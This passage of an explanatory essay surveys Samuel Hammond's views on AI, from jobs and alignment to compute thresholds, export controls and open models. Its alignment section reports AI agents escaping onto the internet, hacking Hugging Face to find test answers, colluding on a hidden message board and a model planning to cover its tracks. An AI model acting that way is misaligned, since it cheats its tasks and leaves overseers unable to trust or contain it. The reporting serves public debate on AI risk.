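But he doubts that AI will leave people permanently without work. He told Docker that earlier fears of this kind rested on the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. One person's spending is another's income, so a society that no longer paid anybody would have no customers. Even if AI could copy any skill, people would still pay for things it cannot supply. A perfect replica of the Mona Lisa would sell for less than the original, because buyers care about the original's history. People also want to live in fashionable neighbourhoods, where space is limited, and more people play chess than ever, although computers play it better. Some of the gains from AI could go into shorter working hours.

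Docker asked what would happen if somebody invented a charming digital chess player and passed it off as human. Hammond replied that whoever collected the money would spend it and create jobs somewhere. That would be true only if the spending eventually reached human workers, but the owner might buy things that other machines make.

Mowshowitz made a similar objection to the *Theses*, where Hammond linked technological unemployment to the collapse of capitalism. Displaced workers used to find new jobs because machines could not do those jobs. If AI can do the new jobs too, Mowshowitz argued, workers can no longer escape unemployment this way, and technological unemployment does not require capitalism to collapse first. He accepted that people would still want some things from other people, but thought this demand was limited.

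Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about the long run, since AGI by definition could do most of the jobs involving thinking that displaced workers might move into. Hammond's argument applies better to the transition, when firms still need people for the tasks AI does badly. Employment figures cannot settle the question until AI can do most of the jobs that displaced workers move into.

### Alignment

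In the 2023 scenario, alignment "turns out to get easier with scale" and the largest models prove "eminently controllable". Hammond told Docker that he partly assumed this for the sake of argument, to show what could go wrong even if alignment was easy, but he also believed much of it. He thought the old fear of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them was largely obsolete, because language models understand context and what people value. He also took universality as a sign that their minds would not be very alien, and researchers were getting better at interpreting what happens inside them.

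Docker objected that a model might say the right things without having learned to want them. Hammond agreed that training a model on human feedback is not the same as aligning it. He compared such models to dogs that look guilty because the look earns them a treat. He was optimistic about AI at roughly human level, but thought some of that optimism might "go out the window" with superintelligence.

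Hammond's scenario ends in about 2045, when engineers in a free city in California switch on a machine with billions of times the computing power of all human brains combined. No government is left that could stop them. Hammond connects his institutional argument to human extinction by arguing that weaker AI, even if it kills nobody, could destroy the institutions people would need to deal with stronger AI. In the *Theses* he called dismissing such risks as science fiction a failure of imagination.

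Hammond also showed an early sign of concern about alignment in the *Theses*, where he wrote that people had been too quick to discount the dangers of reinforcement learning. A model trained on rewards for success may learn to succeed in ways its developers never intended, while a model that only imitates human text has no obvious reason to pursue a goal relentlessly.

By August 2026 he was openly worried. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), he compared the state of alignment to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. When the apprentice chops it in half, he gets two brooms, which flood the room twice as fast. Hammond noted that OpenAI's agents had spent six days undetected on the open internet. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had also reported escapes, and the UK AI Security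 Institute had documented ten cases of AIs taking unsanctioned actions online.

Hammond wrote that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. The evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In either case, they were trying to succeed at their assigned task, which is what one would expect from the danger Hammond described in 2024. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards. But it also describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos came across an answer key, and a tool for reading its internal states showed it working out how to cover its tracks. This exposes the weakness in Hammond's argument from 2023, because a model can understand a rule and still break it. People do this too, so a model's resemblance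 to them is only partly reassuring.

The incidents also cast doubt on Hammond's hope that dangerous AI could be contained. In 2023 he wanted a government project to run dangerous AI experiments in secure facilities. When Docker asked about leaks, Hammond answered that AI should be easier to contain than a virus, since it cannot infect anybody's lungs. Three years later Fowler compared the escapes to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The escapes show that capable agents actively look for ways out. They happened at companies, without the isolation Hammond had proposed, so his facilities might still have contained them.

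According to Astral Codex Ten, Hammond distinguishes between an AI that misbehaves and one that goes rogue, meaning that it has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By this standard, OpenAI's agents misbehaved but did not go rogue. The distinction is useful because a company can still shut down a misbehaving system that runs on its own machines. But the distinction may not stay clear for long. Hammond wrote that the agents had been "surreptitiously colluding" on a hidden message board since early May, which already looks like an attempt to avoid oversight.

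He seems to have refined his view more than reversed it. He was always most optimistic about models that imitate people, and he warned about reinforcement learning two years before the escapes. Still, his forecast that the largest models would be easy to control looks poor so far.

Researchers disagree about how much the escapes should change people's minds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception. The best methods reduced all ten and beat those of 28 experienced researchers. But existing tests could measure these problems, and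 a model that hides its behaviour is harder to score. The newsletter *AI #185* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that alignment is falling behind capabilities and that models are quickly becoming harder to monitor.

### Consciousness

Hammond has also used universality to argue that some AI systems may have experiences. In *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, Hammond (2026) calls the case "quite strong" but says nobody knows. He argues that consciousness helps people learn. For example, a new driver notices every gear change, while an experienced one can cross town almost without thinking. According to one theory, consciousness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Hammond suspects AI agents trained for long, difficult tasks may need a similar model and so develop one. He thinks most kinds of AI are not conscious, but would let the most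 capable systems leave distressing conversations as a precaution.

Convergence between brains and AI systems would show only that they work in similar ways. Concluding that the AI feels anything also requires functionalism, the view that anything that functions as a mind does has a mind. Hammond accepts this view, but many philosophers do not.

### Is superintelligence still avoidable?

In the *Theses*, Hammond argued that the spread of AI was inevitable but that superintelligence was not. He thought two or three American companies were driving the race to build it and could choose differently, and that AI could speed up science and cure diseases without superintelligence. He called creating it "inherently dangerous and destabilizing", even if alignment turned out to be easy. Mowshowitz agreed that humanity could stop short of superintelligence but questioned whether it could make that choice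 in practice.

In November 2026 Hammond wrote that frontier models are "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition". This is compatible with his 2024 statement, because FAI's new term is looser than the word he used then, and he still treats "true Super Intelligence" as something to prepare for.

But Hammond's case for avoiding superintelligence has become weaker. It depended on a gap between AI good enough to transform science and AI too dangerous to build, so that companies could stop in between. He now says that frontier systems make significant scientific contributions and could automate their own research. If the useful systems can build the dangerous ones, companies can no longer avoid superintelligence just by declining to start a separate project, and somebody would have to limit how far AI may improve itself.

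## What does he want governments to do about AI?

Hammond wants governments to keep a close watch on the few companies that train the most powerful models, and to loosen the rules for almost everybody else. His fullest statement of this is *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which he first published on Second Best in 2024. The title borrows from Martin Luther, and so does the form. Most of the theses are a single sentence with no argument attached, under ten headings:

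1. Oversight of AGI labs is prudent
2. Most proposed "AI regulations" are ill-conceived or premature
3. AI progress is accelerating, not plateauing
4. Open source is mostly a red herring
5. Accelerate vs. decelerate is a false dichotomy
6. The AI wave is inevitable, superintelligence isn't
7. Technological transitions cause regime changes
8. Institutional regime changes are packaged deals
9. Dismissing AGI risks as "sci-fi" is a failure of imagination
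10. Biology is an information technology

Mowshowitz responded to all 95 of Hammond's theses. He agreed with 71, disagreed with 23 and was undecided on one, about consciousness. This count slightly overstates their agreement, because some theses are plain facts and others are only claims that something "may" happen. Mowshowitz put his agreement on the rest at about 60 percent. He accepted every thesis about overseeing the AI labs and objected to several about open source. He also reported that Tyler Cowen found the list interesting but did not share Hammond's view.

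### Oversight for a few companies

Hammond wants governments to choose which AI companies to regulate by how much computation they use to train a model, and to require safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost more than $100 million. He does not think this would shut out competitors, because few companies can afford such runs and a test costs little by comparison. He thinks regulating particular uses of AI, or the risk each use carries, is more burdensome than it sounds, though many free-marketeers prefer it, and he cites the EU's AI Act. A rule about AI in hiring, for example, would apply to every employer that uses software to sort applications, while a compute threshold would not affect them.

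Hammond admits that computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. In testimony to the House of Representatives that December, Hammond (2023) said this was roughly a hundred times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI has since estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would make the threshold only about five times as high. As training methods improve, later models can also reach the same ability with less computation and stay under the threshold. Hammond supports thresholds only as a temporary measure.

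Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. The last part of Hammond's theses suggests why a stricter threshold might be wise. He argues that people will eventually be able to design organisms that evolution would never have produced, and that a post-human transition has more ways to go badly than well. But he does not go on to propose a biosecurity programme.

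The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hammond defended this even to readers who doubted that AGI was near, arguing that the disclosures would give the government some warning if it was close and be little burden if it wasn't. Mowshowitz would have preferred a new law but thought Congress incapable of passing one. The weakness of an executive order is that a later president can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's.

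Officials can also abuse this kind of power. In his theses, Hammond highly values official discretion while events are moving fast. But in March 2026, while Anthropic and the Department of War were in court, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) described the government's treatment of the company as the worst recent case of "jawboning", or informal pressure. Discretion over laboratories is safer when a court or legislature can check how officials use it.

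Hammond also doesn't trust the laboratories to govern themselves. He argues that companies with non-profit boards and unpaid chief executives have weaker incentives to avoid catastrophe than an ordinary listed company. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI's Sam Altman was already rich and that he could not see why a salary or more shares would make an executive more careful. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested, however much a company harms others, so their fear of losses is a poor substitute for oversight.

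### Deregulation, states and Washington

Hammond thinks that older laws obstruct the use of AI far more than new AI laws do. A rule that assumes a doctor signs every prescription, for instance, blocks software that could safely renew one. FAI's March post cited Utah, which has approved an AI service for renewals, and recommended more "regulatory sandboxes", in which officials relax existing rules so that companies can try new services. Hammond sees the main benefit of deregulation as letting markets and governments adapt faster. He also thinks it unwise to write a comprehensive AI statute while the technology is changing so quickly.

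Hammond wanted the states to modernise their own services and avoid an incompatible patchwork of safety laws. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which in its final form would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill was close to Hammond's own plan, but he thought such a law should be federal. Mowshowitz agreed, but still saw a strong case for the bill because somebody had to act and Congress would not, and because it could serve as a template. He mainly worried that California might refuse to step aside later.

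Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but California and New York have since enacted other laws on frontier AI. By March 2026, FAI was urging Congress to set national transparency and disclosure requirements like the ones in those laws. So Mowshowitz was right that state laws could provide a template.

The dispute is now about what Congress should offer in return for overriding state laws. FAI described a consensus that Congress should not override them without a national framework. It called the White House's March proposal a major step forward, but noted that it lacked transparency and testing requirements for frontier laboratories and protection for whistleblowers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026), who is not the Justin Bullock who wrote with Hammond, judged a different proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework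 so far. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

Trump moved some way towards Hammond's position on 2 June 2026 by signing an executive order on AI, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the order as a partial return to Biden's policy. It provides for the government to vet advanced models 30 days before release, according to CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an annotated copy of the text. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that participation is voluntary and that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. A company with something to hide can therefore decline to take part, whereas Hammond wanted disclosure to be compulsory.

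### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Hammond made his most ambitious proposal in May 2023, a year before the theses, when he called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under officials in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment, which Hammond hoped would ease the race between them. The government would build data centres with no connection to outside networks, to keep powerful models from escaping. It would also give academics access to large models and train its own models for work with sensitive data.

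Hammond proposed sorting AI research by risk level, as biologists do with their laboratories. Companies could keep building products freely on existing models. To develop models slightly stronger than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the model weights private. They could run the largest experiments only in sealed government facilities. Compute thresholds could separate the levels, though he noted that officials might have to lower them as training became more efficient.

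The aim was to find dangers early. The government would pay for models far larger than any company could justify commercially, to learn what such models could do years before they reached the market. Some researchers would deliberately train models to behave badly so they could study how they fail. Others would study what happens inside a model, which is slow work. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, but for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons did the explanation cover at least 80 percent of the neuron's behavior.

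Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. He revisited the plan in August 2026 with the journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *Fasten Your Bot-belts*. By then, a few billion dollars was no longer enough to put the government years ahead of technology companies, which now spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres.

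Hammond accepted that the project might go straight to building superintelligence, and said he would rather test that possibility under controlled conditions. He argued that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky's followers believe, either humanity is doomed anyway or the project will provide good reason to shut down advanced AI development altogether. This leaves out the case in which humanity would have been fine if nobody had built such a model, but the project builds one.

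In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence before rivals did. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was among those who opposed it. Schmidt and his co-authors feared that China might respond with sabotage. Hammond wanted a Manhattan Project for a different purpose, to study dangerous AI, but a secret American facility with the world's most powerful models might look much the same to China.

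### Pausing and self-improvement

Hammond compared his plan to the Manhattan Project partly to distinguish it from a pause, which Elon Musk and others had called for that spring. The original project tried to master atomic weapons, and Hammond thought AGI would arrive unless governments cracked down on research worldwide, which he considered implausible.

Hammond is less dismissive of slowing down in the theses. He writes that technology develops along branching paths, and that survival probably depends more on which path people take than on how fast they go, unless they go too fast to change paths. Mowshowitz added that people also need time to discover what paths exist.

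That exception comes close to the argument of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* divides their case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and an option to slow it down would help. IFP, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, found good evidence that companies are moving rapidly towards automation, but was much less sure how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended some preparation, partly because a backlash could otherwise produce crude policies such as broad bans on new data centres.

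Hammond's theses also support preparing such an option. He doubted that AI would rapidly make itself god-like, because it would run into limits on computing power, but he thought self-improvement could produce dangerously powerful systems on existing hardware. If so, officials would need to know what laboratories were doing with the chips they already had, not just restrict the supply of new ones.

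### Chips and China

Hammond is much more willing to regulate hardware than software. He argues in the theses that the most robust AI governance will involve chips and infrastructure, which are harder to copy or hide than a program. In August 2026 he and two other conservative policy advocates wrote to House leaders in support of three bills on exports to China. Their letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), argues that advanced chips strengthen China's armed forces as well as its economy, and that legal sales to China worsen shortages in America.

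The table gives each bill's vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee and its main provisions as of December, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Blackwell is a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips.

| Bill | Main provisions | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | 42–2 |
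| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines; gives allies 150 days to align their controls | 36–8 |

In *Export Control Loopholes*, Hammond's FAI colleague Dean Ball (2025) explained that the Dutch company ASML may sell some older equipment to Chinese firms that make ordinary chips, and that those firms stockpile it or divert it to advanced production. Every AI chip that Huawei makes depends on ASML machines of this type. Washington also stops American toolmakers from selling China equipment that Japan's Tokyo Electron can still supply, so American companies lose the business and China gets the machines anyway. Ball acknowledged that controls on the chips themselves could also hurt Nvidia and AMD, which could lose the worldwide community of developers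 who build on their products.

Critics doubt that the controls work. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China's lag in frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, although Washington was tightening controls throughout. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a self-reliant chip industry and get more out of less computing power. Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

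Nobody knows how close Chinese laboratories would be if they could buy all the chips they wanted, so the shrinking gap does not prove that export controls have failed. Hammond and his co-signers cited reports that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on restricted Blackwell chips, partly inside China. If the reports are right, the controls can be evaded, but a leading Chinese laboratory also needed American chips badly enough to evade them. That supports tracking chips more than it supports another ban on selling them.

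As of 4 December 2026, the three bills were close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed them the day before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so.

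### Energy and permits

Hammond does not think chip controls alone can keep America ahead. In *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in American Affairs, he and Farrell Gregory argue that Americans judge the race by who has the best model, while China also cares about who puts AI to use. They write that a superintelligence sitting idle in a data centre would do little for prosperity. A Chinese government plan from August 2025 aims to integrate AI deeply into six broad areas, at a rate of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chinese cities typically pay 30 to 60 percent of what companies spend on renting computing power to train models.

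They also contrast American and Chinese regulation. Washington mostly leaves software alone but makes it slow to build power stations, transmission lines and data centres, while Beijing regulates algorithms and subsidises construction. Their best example is Guizhou, a historically poor, mountainous province with cheap hydroelectric power and no important AI laboratories. In one development zone there, the power company built five substations and 130 dedicated lines for a cluster of data centres. In America, permits, environmental reviews and the wait for a grid connection can take up to a decade.

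But Guizhou also shows how short of chips China is. Its more than fifty data centres should reach about 190 exaflops this year (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). That is roughly the capacity of 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of what xAI has at one site in Memphis. Hammond and Gregory attribute the difference to export controls and to American companies' faith in scaling. China's approach is also wasteful. Xi Jinping complained in 2025 that every province seemed to be pursuing AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

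The essay does not propose that America copy the whole system, which it concedes might look like tyrannical overreach. It suggests that if the United States did not have overlapping authorities, it could put very large data centres on federal land in the West, near power lines and fibre-optic cables. FAI's March post also supported faster permits for data centres that generate their own electricity to avoid raising other people's bills. This applies the deregulation in the theses to construction, and it conflicts less with Hammond's worries about AI than it may seem to, because large data centres are easy for a government to find and inspect.

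### Open-weight models

Hammond calls open source "mostly a red herring" because he expects the most dangerous models to be expensive, and so to come first from large companies that the government can monitor. In 2024 no major open model had proved dangerous, and he considered the benefits immense. He thought restrictions could keep defensive tools from people who need them, and would be pointless for abilities that anyone can cheaply train a model to have. But he did not want companies to release everything. He predicted that within two years frontier models would be so capable that even many open source advocates would consider releasing them dangerous, and he compared doing so to releasing an exotic animal into the wild, which he noted is a felony.

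His forecast that the gap between open and closed models would grow has not held up well. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* finds that DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out (they scored 94.1 and 95.5 on its combined measure). DeepSeek caught up partly because OpenAI had been making its models cheaper and faster rather than smarter. The gap can widen again when the best closed models improve sharply, but open models have stayed much closer than Hammond assumes.

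He also said the dispute was mainly about Meta, then the best-known American company releasing powerful open models. Mowshowitz replied that advocates of open source had real philosophical commitments and should get credit for them. The dispute is now about China, whose laboratories make the best open models. In his essay on China, Hammond notes that Hangzhou pays companies a million yuan for making a model open source.

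Opinion has shifted only partly in the way Hammond predicted. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi still defends open models as a lifeline for academic research, including his own, but accepts that the security concerns are valid. He writes that a company's safeguards can fail, but that leaving a pistol on the table is different from locking it in a cabinet. A closed model also has an owner whom victims can hold responsible.

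Open-weight models matter more to Hammond's wider argument than his phrase suggests. The man who sets an AI agent on his former girlfriend is most dangerous when he can remove the model's safeguards at home. Close oversight of American laboratories would not stop him from downloading a Chinese model, and the US government cannot order Moonshot or DeepSeek to test their models before release. It can slow those companies down mainly by limiting their access to the chips they train on.
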